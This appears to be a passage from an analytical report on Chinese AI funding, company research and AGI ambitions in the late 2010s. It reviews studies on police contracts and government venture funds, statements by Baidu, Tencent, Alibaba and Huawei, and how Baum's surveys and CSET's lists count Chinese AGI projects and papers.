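Three years after their first contract, companies with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than those with data-scarce ones (roughly 0.8 to 2.9, based on the standard error), an increase of 20.2% over the level before the contract. They had also released 2.9 more government products, an increase of 51.9%. Companies with data-scarce contracts also increased their commercial output, by an estimated 5.8 products, so richer data accounts for only about a quarter of the growth that followed a data-rich contract.

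Beraja and colleagues found no sign that companies with data-rich contracts were already increasing their output faster before the contract. These companies were older and had more capital, which might explain their success, but the result held when the economists allowed for such differences. The software categories are less reliable, because in tests the neural network identified the intended customer correctly only 72% of the time. Some "commercial" products may therefore have been for governments, though the result held when the economists kept only the network's highest-confidence classifications. They counted products, which is a poor measure of how good or original each one was.

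The study is good evidence that police contracts helped companies produce more face-recognition software, which is narrow AI. An earlier version, *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), also modelled the downsides and warned that a surveillance state's demand could "distort innovation" and draw resources away from other work.

### Government funds as venture investors

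In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced government funds through up to four layers of sub-funds to the companies that received the money. They found that the funds had put US$184 billion into 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

That total is easy to misuse because it relies on a broad definition of AI and covers a period that runs well past 2020. Beraja and colleagues counted a company as AI if its official registration mentioned any of a list of terms, including "big data", "robotics" and "automation". They found 1.4 million Chinese AI companies this way, whereas New America, in early 2018, cited industry reporting of 400 Chinese AI start-ups. The comparisons between government and private funds are more useful, because the same broad definition applies to both.

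Government funds chose companies with weaker records than private funds did. At the time of investment, the average government-backed company had produced about a third as much software as the average privately backed one. The government-backed companies then grew faster, by around 500% by the end of 2023, but from a lower base, and the privately backed companies still produced more in total. When both government and private investors backed a company, the government invested first in about 71% of cases. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had invested directly rather than through a sub-fund.

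Beraja and colleagues interpret this as a signal from officials to private investors about which companies suited government policy. The order of events fits that explanation, but officials and private investors may both have been responding to the same promising companies. The economists say more evidence is needed on whether the returns justified the cost.

Beraja and colleagues' study is more favourable to government funds than Luong and colleagues are. The latter cite 2018 figures showing that only a quarter of guidance fund investments went to companies at the seed or start-up stage. This is compatible with the study's finding, since the figures cover all industries and a company that has produced little software may still be several years old. Beraja and colleagues also found that government funds were spread more widely than private ones, with a larger presence in poorer provinces,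 and suggest that they reached good companies that private investors had missed. Luong and colleagues' sources instead attributed the wide spread to local officials following a fashion.

### Near-term products or a base for AGI

Almost all these channels rewarded products that companies could sell or demonstrate within a few years. Police forces bought working systems, and cities paid for smart factories. Fund managers answered to finance officials who, according to a Chinese market research firm, cared mainly about preserving the value of state assets. Even managers who promised "patient capital" had fairly short horizons. One said technology investments needed at least five or six years, while most AI researchers surveyed in 2016 thought human-level machines were decades away.

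Some money was meant for longer-term work. In a policy for the city's main technology district, the Beijing Municipal Government (2020) promised a 2 billion yuan fund for AI scientists starting companies and a 1 billion yuan guidance fund, under a heading about "early-stage and long-term AI projects". These were announcements too, and "long-term" did not necessarily mean AGI.

Private funds put 21% of their investment into AI by Beraja and colleagues' definition, compared with 23% for government funds, and both favoured much the same industries. Private investors could have backed AGI, but there is no sign in these figures that they were keener on it than officials were. The state therefore did not necessarily draw money away from AGI.

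A better defence of the spending is that it built up companies, skills and data that general models later needed. SenseTime, the clearest case, built its business on computer vision with state customers and investors. It later sold more shares partly to pay for "large model research", according to Slaughter and May, a law firm that worked on the sale. Larsen also noted that national-team companies had released their own deep learning frameworks, such as Baidu's PaddlePaddle. Developers can use such frameworks for language models as well as face recognition. After data-rich contracts, companies also produced more software for storing and moving data, which suggests they were learning to handle large datasets.

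The argument is weaker for the data itself, because street-camera footage is of little use for training a language model. On skills, neither of the econometric studies tracks engineers from subsidised companies to the teams that built later models. Even if the legacy was useful, that would not show that anyone planned it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that China's leaders were "seemingly surprised" by their developers' success when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a general-purpose reasoning model, in early 2025.

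City funds turned to general models once such models had been shown to work. In December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, Shanghai created a fund for large language models with an initial 1 billion yuan (Jin 2024, *Shanghai Sets Up Embodied Intelligence, LLM Funds With USD140.8 Million Each*).

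## What companies invested in and what they said about AGI

Baidu spent about 10 billion yuan (US$1.5 billion) on research and development in 2017, more than eleven times what the science ministry offered for the AI megaproject's 2018 tasks. At least one Chinese company could therefore have paid for a serious AGI programme without state help.

Most of the company statements about general AI that Hannas and colleagues collected date from 2021, after the American laboratory OpenAI released GPT-3, the large language model that preceded ChatGPT. The table gives each company's earliest dated statement from either the Hannas study or Synced, a technology news site.

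| Company | Main research unit | Earliest dated statement about general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Institute of Deep Learning (2013) | 2017: the national laboratory it led would "build a research platform for general AI" |
| Huawei | Noah's Ark Lab | December 2017: one engineer's paper on an "engineering approach" to AGI |
| Horizon Robotics | General AI Lab (2018) | 2018: the laboratory's name |
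| Tencent | AI Lab (2016) | December 2019: research on games would advance the "ultimate goal" of AGI |
| Alibaba | DAMO Academy (2017) | June 2021: it wanted the world's leading general AI model |
| iFlytek | iFlytek Research | None |
| SenseTime | SenseTime Research | None |

### Baidu

The 10 billion yuan figure comes from Baidu's head, Robin Li. *How Baidu Plans to Win the Artificial Intelligence Market* (Nusca, 2017) quotes him as saying, "All of that is AI related, if you think search is an AI problem." Seven months earlier, he had claimed only that "most" of the company's research money went to AI. Baidu reported research spending of 3.2 billion yuan for the third quarter of 2017, up 24% from a year earlier, mainly because of staff costs. That is consistent with Li's total but does not show how much of it went to AI, so the 10 billion yuan is best treated as an upper limit on Baidu's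 AI spending.

Baidu tied its AI work closely to products from the start. In a 2013 conference demonstration, it listed voice search, image search, advertising, text recognition and translation among the services that already used deep learning. *Who Will Win Practical Artificial Intelligence* (2017) says Baidu had what was then the world's largest neural network, with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns), and that the aim was to rank web pages better. By 2018 Baidu also had a pocket translator, a joint-venture online bank and licences to test self-driving cars on Beijing's roads.

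Baidu's first use of reinforcement learning, a method central to AlphaGo in which a program improves by trial and error, was also commercial. The company reported in early 2018 that it had started using the method in the system that sells its advertising.

### Baidu's national laboratory

The strongest early evidence that Baidu was interested in AGI is that it led the National Engineering Laboratory of Deep Learning Technology and Application. This was one of 19 national engineering laboratories that the National Development and Reform Commission approved in early 2017, after calling for proposals in August 2016. It opened on 2 March 2017, more than four months before the 2017 Plan appeared. Synced's *China’s National Engineering Laboratory of Deep Learning Technology was Established at Baidu* (2017) reports that Li was "very content" with the laboratory as the outcome of his "China Brain"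 proposal.

Hannas and colleagues take the laboratory's statement about general AI from a Tsinghua University web page. The Chinese text, 打造通用人工智能的研究平台, is ambiguous in much the same way as the phrase in the 2017 Plan. It most naturally means "build a research platform for general AI", but it could also mean "build a general-purpose platform for AI research", which better describes what Baidu went on to offer.

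Synced's *Baidu leads China’s Construction of the Upcoming National Engineering Laboratory* (2017) lists the laboratory's seven official fields: deep learning, computer vision, computer hearing, biometric identification, human-computer interaction, standards and intellectual property. General AI was not one of them. The partners included Tsinghua and Beihang universities. Lin Yuanqing, who ran Baidu's deep learning institute, wanted the laboratory to work on harder versions of familiar problems, such as recognising speech in noisy places or keeping up a conversation over several turns.

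It is unclear how much of a physical laboratory there was. *Search giant Baidu to head up research platform to develop technology* (2017), a repost of a South China Morning Post story, said it would be a research network based mostly online, with no physical presence, but Synced described an unveiling on Baidu's campus. Baidu was to supply the software, equipment and expert support, so the laboratory's output is hard to separate from the company's own.

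Baidu's slide deck *PaddlePaddle* (January 2019) is the best record of that output. Baidu had released PaddlePaddle, its free deep learning framework, before the laboratory opened. The slides present the laboratory as a "Deep Learning National Team" that provided an engineering platform, development tools, open data and training. By then Baidu had added a service for people who couldn't program, which they had used to build more than 20,000 models, and an online workshop with 46,000 developers and 3,700 datasets.

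The slides show customers using these tools to sort peaches, inspect magnet parts, match job applicants to vacancies and watch for smoking in industrial plants. Beijing Forestry University used them to find red turpentine beetles in an hour instead of a week, with about 90% accuracy. AutoDL came closest to generality. It designed neural networks automatically and could adapt a trained network to a new task with few examples. Its test tasks all used pictures, of birds, furniture, home decoration and skin disease, so the tests only showed it adapting to new kinds of image.

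The laboratory and Baidu also set up a "Whampoa College", named after a famous military academy, to train companies' "chief AI architects". The slides advertised it in January 2019, but Hannas and colleagues date its founding to that August. Its stated purpose was to help companies "solve real business problems".

The slides do not mention general AI. They were a sales pitch to developers and cloud companies, who had little use for news of speculative research, so some general AI research may have gone unmentioned. But Xu Wei, chief scientist of Baidu's deep learning institute, evidently thought he needed to go elsewhere to pursue it. He left to run the General AI Lab that the chip designer Horizon Robotics opened in California in 2018. Hannas and colleagues quote him on "present AI's extremely numerous shortcomings" and on his wish for a small team devoted to general AI. A job advertisement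 for the lab was more direct than anything Baidu said in this period: "Our mission is to build artificial general intelligence".

### Tencent's game-playing programs

Tencent opened its AI Lab in April 2016 with the slogan "Make AI everywhere". The lab's director, Zhang Tong, led 70 scientists and worked with 300 engineers to put AI into Tencent's products, according to *An AI On The Prize*, Asian Scientist's 2018 interview with him. TechNode (2019) reports that the lab had more than 250 people and, according to executives, no performance targets. Zhang left at the end of 2018 to return to academia.

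Zhang did not seem to expect AGI soon. In January 2018 he thought machines were probably 15 years away from natural speech. He was most excited by a long-term project to connect language with vision, speech and action, first in virtual worlds and eventually in the real one. The project was meant to go beyond games, which he called "very simulated".

Tencent's best-known AI research was nevertheless on a game, its own *Honor of Kings*. Two teams of five players each choose characters called heroes and try to destroy the other side's base, without being able to see everything the enemy is doing. The program, Juewu (Wukong AI in some English reports), improved quickly:

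- **December 2018:** Wu, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Macro Strategy Model for MOBA Game AI*, reported that a team of five AI players won 48% of its matches against human teams ranked in the top 1%.
- **August 2019:** Juewu beat a professional team in Kuala Lumpur, and a one-against-one version won 99.8% of more than 2,100 games at a Shanghai trade fair.
- **February to April 2020:** It won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams.
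- **May 2020:** It won 97.7% of 642,047 public matches, which Tencent opened only to top-ranked players.

The hard part was the number of possible line-ups. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) counts the ways to pick ten heroes and split them into two teams of five. A pool of 17 heroes, the limit for OpenAI's program for a similar game, gives about 4.9 million line-ups, while Tencent's pool of 40 gives about 214 billion. When the researchers trained a program on random line-ups from the larger pool, it was still far below professional level after 480 hours.

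Tencent solved this by starting with easier tasks. It divided the 40 heroes into four groups of ten and trained a separate "teacher" network on one fixed line-up from each group. It then trained a single "student" network to imitate all four teachers before training the student network on random line-ups. The whole process took 336 hours on 320 graphics processors and 35,000 CPUs. Tencent's cluster could run six or seven such experiments at once, which is better evidence of serious investment than most of the budgets companies announced.

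Tencent connected this work to AGI before the rush of such statements in 2021. In December 2019, Synced's *Tencent AI ‘Juewu’ Beats Top MOBA Gamers* (2019) reported that the company believed research on game-playing agents would in the long run advance the "ultimate goal" of AGI. After the public matches in May 2020, the South China Morning Post reported that Tencent thought complex games could be a key step towards AGI. The paper on the 40-hero program was more modest, comparing mastery of the game to milestones such as AlphaGo and listing the addition of the remaining heroes and shorter training as future work.

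The program was very narrow and could play only this one game. Its final network had 17 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the size of Baidu's earlier network for ranking web pages. It read 9,227 measurements, such as health and gold, mostly straight from the game, so it did not learn to see. Game experts helped divide its rewards into five categories. According to *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the one-against-one version halved a reward's weight for every 46 seconds it lay in the future. That was long enough for a fight but too short for most of what people would call planning. The researchers expected their methods to work on similar games and perhaps on robots making decisions in real time.

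Tencent had good reasons to fund this research even without any interest in AGI. *Honor of Kings* had earned nearly US$2 billion in 2018, according to GamesBeat's *Tencent’s Honor of Kings AI beats a team of pros* (2019). The researchers built a tool to check whether changing one hero would unbalance the game, which designers had previously needed months of human matches to find out. They also supplied computer opponents and a stand-in for players who lost their connection. Tencent's interest in AGI may well have been sincere, since OpenAI and DeepMind were also using games to develop general methods. But its statements about AGI required no extra investment, because the same research was already useful to its largest product.

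### Alibaba and Huawei

Alibaba announced the largest spending plan. When it opened the DAMO Academy in October 2017, it said it would spend more than US$15 billion on research and development over three years. The plan covered more than AI. Hannas and colleagues count 16 laboratories at the academy, working on everything from machine intelligence to quantum technology, with sites in Beijing, Hangzhou and five places abroad. Alibaba's main AI products were for its shopping sites, its cloud business and city management. Hannas and colleagues were looking for evidence of interest in general AI, but the earliest Alibaba statement about it that they give is from June 2021.

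Huawei's main AI products were its Ascend chips, announced in 2018, and computing systems used for "Safe Cities", its public security business. Its Noah's Ark Lab had been doing AI research since at least 2014. Hannas and colleagues write that Huawei engineers "contemplated" approaches to AGI as early as 2017, citing a single-author paper from the company's compiler and programming language laboratory. The paper shows that somebody at Huawei was thinking about AGI, but it is not evidence of company policy.

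According to Hannas and colleagues, Huawei had a five-year investment plan premised on achieving general AI by 2030, followed by a superintelligence able to build AI machines itself. Their source is a January 2020 report in the Chinese edition of a South Korean newspaper, *Donga Ilbo*. Its headline put the investment at US$1.5 trillion, which is more than ten times Huawei's annual revenue and so must be a mistake, probably for US$1.5 billion. An error that large makes the report poor evidence for the rest of the plan. Hannas and colleagues also say that Huawei took its first formal step into general AI in May 2021, more than a year after the report, when it agreed to build a platform in Wuhan with the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation.

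### iFlytek, SenseTime and smaller companies

Hannas and colleagues left iFlytek and SenseTime off their list of ten leading organisations that pursued general AI through mainstream methods. iFlytek, the voice recognition company, appears in their study only as a partner of brain research centres in Shanghai. Hannas and colleagues also looked for a stated link between general AI and SenseTime or its three main rivals in computer vision but could not establish one.

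SenseTime was thought to be possibly working towards AGI because it had studied very large neural networks since 2017 and in January 2022 announced a "super-large general AI infrastructure". But in the Chinese, 超大规模AI通用基础设施, the word for "general" comes after "AI" and describes the infrastructure, so SenseTime was announcing general-purpose computing facilities for AI. Its research on large networks is better evidence that it was pursuing AGI, though a company can want a bigger network simply to recognise faces more accurately.

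A few small companies said they were working on AGI. Former Alibaba executives and engineers founded one, Inspir.ai, in August 2017 and called it a "general artificial intelligence company" that would build agents able to learn, decide and evolve by themselves. Another, Cyntek, started in Singapore in 2016 and had branches in Beijing and Shanghai. So it was already respectable for a Chinese start-up to promise general AI in 2017, but these companies were far smaller than SenseTime or iFlytek.

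### Why the money went to vision, speech and finance

Computer vision attracted some of the largest investments of the period. In spring 2018, Jack Clark led an issue of his AI research newsletter with the news that SenseTime, a Chinese facial recognition start-up, had raised $600 million. Inspir.ai's first large round, which came only in 2021, raised 300 million yuan (US$47 million). Two companies are too few to represent venture capital as a whole, but a gap of nearly thirteen to one is about what one would expect, given how much easier it was to sell face recognition.

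Buyers of vision and speech systems already knew what they wanted and could check a supplier's accuracy. In 2017 Baidu advertised 97% accuracy for speech recognition and 99.7% for face recognition, and its face recognition was in use at entrance gates and in financial risk control. Banks and lenders also keep long records of which borrowers repaid, which is the kind of labelled data that deep learning needs. An AGI project in 2017 had no such customers or data, and no accepted way to measure its progress.

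Labour costs were another reason start-ups needed income quickly. Zhu Jun, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, complained in 2017 that companies such as Baidu and Alibaba were paying his university's students millions, which raised costs for everyone and left less for research.

In early 2018 The Diplomat reported concern about an AI bubble. Venture investment in China then fell steeply, and by 2019 start-ups of all kinds were struggling to raise money. The preference for applications was already clear when money was easy to raise, so the downturn can't have caused it. But the downturn probably strengthened it, since companies could survive a bad year on police or bank contracts but not on a long-term research goal alone.

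Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had run Google's business in China, argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that this preference gave China an advantage. He wrote that the big discovery, deep learning, had already been made, so AI was moving from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. Implementation would depend less on a few brilliant scientists and more on plenty of data, determined entrepreneurs, many competent engineers and a helpful government. He thought China had all four, and expected it to match or overtake the United States even if most of the leading researchers stayed in America.

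Lee's argument depends on no further discovery of similar importance coming soon. But the year before his book came out, Google researchers published such a discovery, the transformer, which is the network design behind today's large language models. That weakens his claim that the age of discovery was over. Google published the design openly, though, and Chinese companies later built large models with it, which is the kind of implementation Lee said they would be good at.

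Lee also invested in AI companies, so he had an interest in the conclusion. In January 2018 he began to lead a Beijing institute, and one of its three centres did basic research. But he remained unenthusiastic about AGI, and in December 2021 he suggested in *Wired* that people stop using it as "the ultimate test of AI". Managers who agreed with him could choose not to pursue AGI without feeling that they were falling behind.

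### Alibaba's M6 and DeepSeek

In June 2021 Alibaba's DAMO Academy announced M6, a trillion-parameter model that worked with both text and images. Hannas and colleagues translate its goal as "becoming the world's leading AGI model", but the Chinese term they give, 通用性的人工智能, means roughly "AI with general applicability" and is weaker than the usual term for AGI. Five months later, Alibaba was using the idea in something like its stronger sense. Zhou Jingren, who ran the academy's data analytics and intelligence laboratory, said the aim was to bring M6 to "a level close to human beings" on the way to general AI.

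By the time Zhou said this, M6 had ten trillion parameters. According to Pandaily's *Alibaba DAMO Academy Creates World’s Largest AI Pre-Training Model*, the academy trained that version in ten days on 512 GPUs. Such a short training run suggests that the model had learned much less than its size implied. The uses DAMO described were in e-commerce and manufacturing. *Key Technologies and Applications of Extremely Large-Scale Multimodal Pre-Trained Model M6* (2022), by Lin, Zhou and Yang, who worked on the model, also stressed industrial applications.

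The laboratory dated from 2017, but the aim appears to have been new. Alibaba and others started talking about general AI about a year after GPT-3 appeared. Baidu worked with Pengcheng Laboratory, a state-supported institute in Shenzhen, to build a language model with 260 billion parameters in 2021, and Huawei worked with the same institute on one with 200 billion. Tencent was the exception, because it had been saying since 2019 almost exactly what its laboratory said in July 2021, that game research would be a key step towards AGI.

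DeepSeek had even less connection with the AGI statements of the late 2010s. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, his hedge fund, and AGI was its stated aim from the start. It inherited the profits, engineers and large stock of chips that High-Flyer had acquired in the earlier period by using machine learning to trade shares.

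## Counts of AGI projects and research papers

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to list every active AGI project in the world. It listed 45, most of them in the United States. CSET later listed about 30 Chinese organisations that it thought were pursuing general AI, and collected 850 Chinese papers on related topics. Baum's survey suggests that AGI was a minor interest in China, while CSET's work suggests that a good part of the country's research system was pursuing it. Most of the difference comes from what each chose to count.

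### The project surveys of 2017 and 2020

Baum repeated the survey three years later with two colleagues and much the same method. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) included any project that called itself an AGI project or was trying to build something regarded as AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. Groups that worked solely on deep learning qualified only if they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI, because there was too much other deep learning research to check project by project. A project also had to show some activity within three years, such as a paper or an updated website, but not progress.

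For the first survey, Baum went through 11 technical surveys, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of AGI conference papers, and two online lists. He also ran keyword searches on Google and Google Scholar. The 2020 survey added suggestions from readers and searches of the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank that Baum runs, reports that the 45 projects of 2017 were spread across 30 countries. Six were based in China, all of them small, though some belonged to organisations that could have expanded them quickly. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 projects, 32 based in the United States and five in China. Britain had four, and Australia, Canada, Russia and Switzerland had three each. China was also a partner in four projects led from other countries. Six of the nine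 projects with a Chinese base or partner also involved the United States.

| Project counted as Chinese | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu Research | Yes | Yes |
| Tencent AI Lab | Yes | Yes |
| China Brain Project, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Yes | Yes |
| Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Yes | Yes |
| SingularityNET, an online market for AI programs | Yes | No, reclassified as Dutch |
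| Real AI, Hong Kong | Yes | No, inactive |
| He4o | No | Yes |

The count fell from six to five only because SingularityNET was reclassified, so the drop is not a sign of falling Chinese interest. Each project also counts as one, though the projects were very unequal. He4o was one programmer's work on GitHub, described in Chinese as a kind of "information entropy reduction machine". The China Brain Project was a national programme in neuroscience, medicine and brain-inspired computing.

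Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded only goals that a project or its staff had stated publicly. They classed the China Brain Project's goals as both intellectual and humanitarian because it aimed to understand human cognition and reduce the burden of brain disease. The Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence had only intellectual goals, and He4o's founder hoped to "improve everyone's life". Fitzgerald and colleagues found no stated goal for Baidu Research. It had claimed to be working on AGI in 2018, but by 2020 AGI no longer seemed to be a significant theme there.

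Worldwide, nine of the 72 projects had military links, seven of them American and two Chinese. No Chinese project had a known military link in 2017. The two Chinese projects, both at the Academy of Sciences, were linked to the Academy of Military Medical Sciences. The China Brain Project had a partnership with it, while the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence was linked only by a single co-written paper. Fitzgerald and colleagues generally did not count co-authorship as a partnership when they recorded a project's countries and institutions, so they applied a looser standard to military links. They found no public sign that any country's military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but they did not look for secret programmes.

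The same two Chinese projects were the only ones in the world based solely in a government body. This is relevant to whether the Chinese state was interested in AGI, although Fitzgerald and colleagues describe the Academy of Sciences as heavily academic and saw no large government AGI project anywhere.

They identified no position on safety for 38 of the 72 projects, including Baidu, He4o and both of the Academy's projects. The missing position is misleading for the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence, because Zeng Yi, who runs it according to Hannas and colleagues, had led the group that wrote the Beijing AI Principles, which cover risks from AGI.

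### Why the surveys undercount

The second survey, by Fitzgerald and colleagues, found 25 projects active in 2017 that Baum's first survey had not listed, raising that year's total from 45 to 70. Six of them had not been publicly visible at the time. Many of the others were found only because the second survey used new sources, Crunchbase and GitHub, which supplied 25 of the 39 projects that were new to the 2020 list. Nearly all the additions were small, which suggests that Baum had already found most of the large projects that were visible in English.

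That is less reassuring about China, because the 2020 searches were in English only. A Chinese laboratory could announce an AGI goal on its website and publish in Chinese journals without appearing in the search results. Reading the AGI conference papers would not have helped much either, because China has had its own annual AGI conference since 2016, and neither survey lists that conference's proceedings among its sources.

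Language may explain why the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2018, is not among the 72 projects. Hannas and colleagues report that it aimed to build "strong artificial intelligence", which seems to meet the rule for inclusion. But language cannot explain every omission, because Horizon Robotics' General AI Lab, which was in California and advertised in English, is also missing.

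Both totals are therefore minimum counts of the projects that met the rule. The number of serious attempts to build AGI could be lower, because some of the smallest entries were hobbies that took up less than one person's working time.

### CSET's list of organisations

Hannas and colleagues started from Chinese-language sources. They chose organisations for their professional standing, accomplishments, published research and declarations of intent, as reported on Chinese websites they considered reliable. They did not set a minimum for any of these, and they called the result a "seed list" for further research. It has three groups of ten:

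- **Mainstream AI:** Baidu, Alibaba's DAMO Academy, Tencent, Huawei, JD.com's research institute, Pengcheng Laboratory, Horizon Robotics, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and Bohai University.
- **Brain-inspired AI:** the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and nine centres for brain research, most of them in Beijing or Shanghai.
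- **Brain-computer interfaces and brain-like chips:** mainly university laboratories, with a start-up, a privately funded institute and, again, the Institute of Automation.

The list has 29 different organisations, because the Institute of Automation appears twice. At least ten of them did not exist when the State Council released the 2017 Plan, so the list is a poor guide to how many organisations were pursuing general AI at that time.

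The third group requires the broadest definition of general AI. Hannas and colleagues included brain-computer interfaces because linking a person to a machine might produce a more capable intelligence than either alone. One entry is a centre at Shanghai's Ruijin Hospital, founded in 2020. It may produce useful neuroscience, but its stated purpose is to treat depression and similar illnesses with implants. Bohai University is in the first group largely because of Liu Kai, who promotes AGI from its college of education and chairs sessions of the Chinese AGI conference.

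### CSET's collection of papers

The 2022 list depended heavily on what organisations said about themselves. A year later CSET tested such claims against papers that Chinese scientists had published between 2018 and 2022.

The analysts began with twelve categories of research that might help AI become more general. Three were abilities that machines lacked or had only in part: awareness, memory and "sensemaking", which covered reasoning, causation and common sense. The other nine were brain-inspired AI, reinforcement learning, brain-like hardware, perception, pattern recognition, artificial emotion, generative models, robots that learn by acting in the world, and applications that combine people with machines. The analysts wrote search terms in Chinese and English for each category, and also searched for "brain-inspired AI" and "general purpose AI" by name.

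They ran the terms through large databases of papers, including the main Chinese one, CNKI, and narrowed the results in several stages:

1. The first searches produced about 500 documents. The analysts removed pure neuroscience and studies that merely used AI to analyse brain data. They kept machine-learning research aimed at human-like abilities, even if it owed nothing to brain science.
2. They scored what was left. An expert's approval was worth two points, and a paper got one point each for a good journal, national funding, many citations and many downloads. Papers with three points or more went into an "interesting" group, about a third of the total.
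3. They searched for other work by the authors of those papers, which brought the collection to 506.
4. They then searched for leading scientists from CSET's earlier studies, grant codes, related papers, the websites of Chinese AI institutes and English-language publications. After more pruning, they had 850 papers.

In the second step, papers earned points for prominence as well as relevance. A paper could reach three points without the expert's approval if it appeared in a good journal, had national funding and attracted many citations. This affected which authors the analysts followed up.

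The 850 papers had more than 2,000 authors and came from 370 Chinese institutions. CSET assigned 105 of the papers to more than one category. A separate category contained 61 papers that discussed AGI in general without tackling a specific problem.

Most of the AI research CSET found was routine. The analysts excluded thousands of papers on subjects such as self-driving cars, drones, "safe cities" and teaching, along with an unusually large number on recognising faces, emotions and gaits. CSET gives no exact figure, but if "thousands" means at least 2,000, the 850 papers were at most about 30% of the total. They were a far smaller share of all Chinese AI research. According to Hannas and colleagues, the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had 1,316 AI papers in CNKI's journals in 2020 alone.

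CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were "genuine". The collection shows that Chinese scientists were studying all twelve categories. But researchers elsewhere also studied learning from few examples, memory and perception, often to improve narrow products. CSET did not collect another country's papers in the same way, so there is no baseline for judging whether 850 is a lot.

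Of 20 organisations that CSET had earlier identified as focused on AGI, 17 appear in the collection, with an average of 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. CSET takes this as confirmation of its earlier choices, but the result partly follows from its method. The analysts had searched for scientists from their earlier studies and looked through the websites of AI institutes, so these organisations were likely to be well represented.

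CSET also says that five institutions in Beijing produced 587 papers, or 70% of the collection. The 587 is the sum of their separate totals:

| Institution | Papers |
|---|---|
| Peking University | 153 |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | 152 |
| Tsinghua University | 139 |
| University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | 104 |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | 39 |

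A paper with authors at two of these institutions counts twice, so the real share is almost certainly below 70%. The 370 institutions averaged 3.9 papers each, which gives about 1,440 institutional credits for 850 papers, or 1.7 per paper. The five had about 41% of those credits. Beijing was still clearly the main centre.

The papers' dates are a bigger problem for the late 2010s. The average date is 2021, and the analysts searched the proceedings of two leading international conferences only for 2021 and 2022, so much of the collection appeared after GPT-3. An earlier CSET study, which fits the period better, used a computer-generated sample of 352 Chinese papers on brain-inspired AI with an average date of 2016. It also found research in all the areas it looked for. This is reasonable evidence that scientists were working on these topics before the 2017 Plan, but, like the later collection,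 it is weak evidence of their purpose.

### How to count the Tianjic chip

Counts of AGI projects depend heavily on how AGI is defined, as the Tianjic computer chip shows. A Tsinghua University team led by Shi Luping announced the chip in 2019. It can run both the neural networks used in ordinary AI and models that imitate the brain more closely.

Under the project surveys' rule, Tianjic does not count toward China's total. Fitzgerald and colleagues listed the chip in an appendix of "other notable projects" because a team that makes hardware for AGI is not itself building an AGI. They treated chips from IBM and Intel the same way.

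Hannas and colleagues counted Shi's centre as one of China's major organisations pursuing general AI because brain-like chips were part of one of their three routes. In CSET's collection of papers, the same work could count several times, once for each paper. Brain-like chips come under "hardware", so a paper on Tianjic and another on the software the team announced a year later would add two to the total.

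So the same work counts as zero, one, or two or more, with no disagreement about what the team did. The project surveys' answer is better for finding out who was trying to build a complete AGI. CSET's approach is better for finding out who was working on parts that an AGI might need, but its totals can grow very large. The number of papers changes just as much with the definition:

| What the count includes | Chinese papers, 2018–2022 |
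|---|---|
| Papers about AGI in general | 61 |
| CSET's 850 papers on possible precursors | 850 |
| The same, plus papers on brain-computer interfaces | Up to about 4,900 |

CSET found 4,078 papers on brain-computer interfaces but left most of them for another study, noting that only a few focused specifically on AGI. A year earlier, CSET's analysts had treated these interfaces as one of China's three main routes to general AI.

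### Why the two pictures differ

The 2020 survey and CSET's list both include many of the core organisations, among them Baidu, Tencent and the Institute of Automation, which runs the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence. They differ most on organisations whose connection with AGI was indirect or recent.

Fitzgerald and colleagues looked carefully for an AGI project at Alibaba in 2020 and found none. Hannas and colleagues included Alibaba in 2022, mainly because of statements the company made in 2021 and 2022. Both decisions were reasonable at the time.

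The disagreement over Xiamen University was about evidence. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis had run an "artificial brain" project there until 2011. Baum left it off the 2017 list, and it was not on the 2020 list either. Hannas and colleagues searched again in 2021, in both Chinese and English. They found a new AI institute with an unusually large number of permanent or potentially permanent posts, a professor who called a particular machine-learning problem the "key to AGI", and another who wrote papers with Ben Goertzel. They also counted 93 papers that the university's researchers had written with Tencent staff. They admitted that they had not found an active AGI programme, but called this "likely a distinction without a difference". The distinction would have been decisive for Baum, because related research interests do not amount to a project.

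The groups also had different purposes. Baum and colleagues wanted to know who might build AGI anywhere in the world and how governments could regulate them. Hannas and colleagues wanted the United States to set up an early warning system for Chinese advances. A watch list should include doubtful cases, since missing a real programme could do more harm than following a false lead. The number of entries on such a list is therefore a poor measure of how many real programmes there were.

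CSET's analysts searched widely and read Chinese well, but they still missed things. Although they had followed Chinese AI for years, they had not noticed that Wuhan University's School of Information Management was a major producer of AI research. They were surprised to find it second in the country for AI papers in CNKI's journals, with 1,249 in 2020. That total does not mean the school was working on AGI.

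### Money, quality and intent

Neither kind of count measures spending. The project surveys sort projects by approximate size, mainly the number of staff, and CSET's collection has no budgets. The counts can be misleading because a project with a very large grant still counts as one project. From incomplete data, Hannas and colleagues found 69 grants by the National Natural Science Foundation in 2018 for research linking AI and the brain, worth US$8.1 million in total. They left out one grant for brain mapping because it was so unusual. At US$10.2 million, it was worth more than the other 69 together.

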